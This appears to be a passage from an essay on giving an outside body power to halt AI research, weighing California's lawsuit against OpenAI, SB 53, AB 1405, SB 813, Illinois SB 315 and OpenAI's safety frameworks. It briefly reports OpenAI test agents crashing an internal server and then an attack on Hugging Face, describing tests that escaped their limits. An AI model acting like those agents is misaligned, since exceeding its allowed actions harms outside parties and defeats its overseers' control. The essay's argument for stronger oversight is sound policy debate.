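California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports no claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 memorandum. It reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, including the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee the business. No court has ruled on the allegations. An injunction against unsafe testing would be the closest thing yet to an outside order to halt research at an AI company.

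### What the White House accord and state laws add

The White House accord of September 2026 gave companies a reason to admit more outside examiners, but it gave no examiner the power to halt research or a release. OpenAI says its agreements with evaluators support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored an unfavorable assessment would face criticism but no penalty.

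California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can leave out promises it does not want a court to enforce.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop further development once a model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The coalition Not For Private Gain found no such commitment in the separate framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The newer framework also applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. If the coalition is right, OpenAI's promise to stop development is voluntary, and the company faces legal penalties only for breaking less demanding promises.

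California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. The register would help outsiders find out who had audited a model and whether anyone had complained about the auditor. The bill would not require a company to follow an auditor's advice.

As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm its model caused. A certifier could therefore put pressure on a developer by withholding or withdrawing a certificate. But the developer could continue training without one. It could also look for a more lenient certifier, as sponsors of medical studies can with commercial review boards.

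Illinois SB 315 appears to rely mainly on outside audits of large developers. An audit can give an attorney general the evidence needed for a lawsuit, but it usually covers months of past work. To stop a dangerous run in time, a law would have to specify which official can order a temporary halt and what evidence that official needs.

### The case against outside halting authority

The most practical objection to letting an external advisory body halt research is speed. OpenAI says it can now stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. It expects staff to pause suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A panel of professors in several time zones could not act that quickly, and a company that had to wait for them would be less safe.

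Employees could have the power to stop a run at once, while an outside body decided whether it could resume. The events before the Hugging Face attack show why that might help. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack came the following weekend. A panel whose approval was needed to restart the tests would have had three days to ask why the agents had crashed the server.

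An outside panel might still have approved OpenAI's restart of the tests. Outsiders usually know less than the engineers who built the system, and even those engineers had misunderstood what the agents were doing. A panel that lacks expertise may stop harmless work because it looks strange, or miss a danger because the company's explanation sounds convincing. This is a strong reason to give the panel full-time technical staff and direct access to the logs, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with the company. OpenAI's engineers had the expertise and still restarted the tests, and unlike an outside reviewer, they had a schedule to keep.

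I find the accountability objection harder to answer. Shareholders can sue directors or vote them out, and voters can replace an attorney general. Members of an outside panel could cost a company a billion dollars by mistake and still keep their university jobs. They would also need insurance against lawsuits, and if the company paid for it, they would depend on the company again.

A charter could limit each halt to, say, 14 days and require the panel to publish its reasons. A longer halt would need the approval of a court or a public agency. The panel could then prevent a rushed decision without an unelected body gaining permanent control over the company. A mistaken halt would still harm the company, but the company would know the maximum length in advance.

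Companies most often object that their rivals would not stop. If one laboratory halts a run and another builds the same dangerous model a month later, the public may be no safer. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, but he also says that individual developers can do a lot to improve matters on their own, including by slowing down.

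The objection about competitors is much weaker when the danger comes from the run itself. Stopping the test that led to the Hugging Face attack would have prevented it whatever OpenAI's competitors were doing. Competitors' progress matters more when the fear is that someone will eventually misuse an ability that several companies are close to building. An outside body could therefore start with the power to halt tests and training runs that have escaped their limits, since competition gives a company little reason to continue them.
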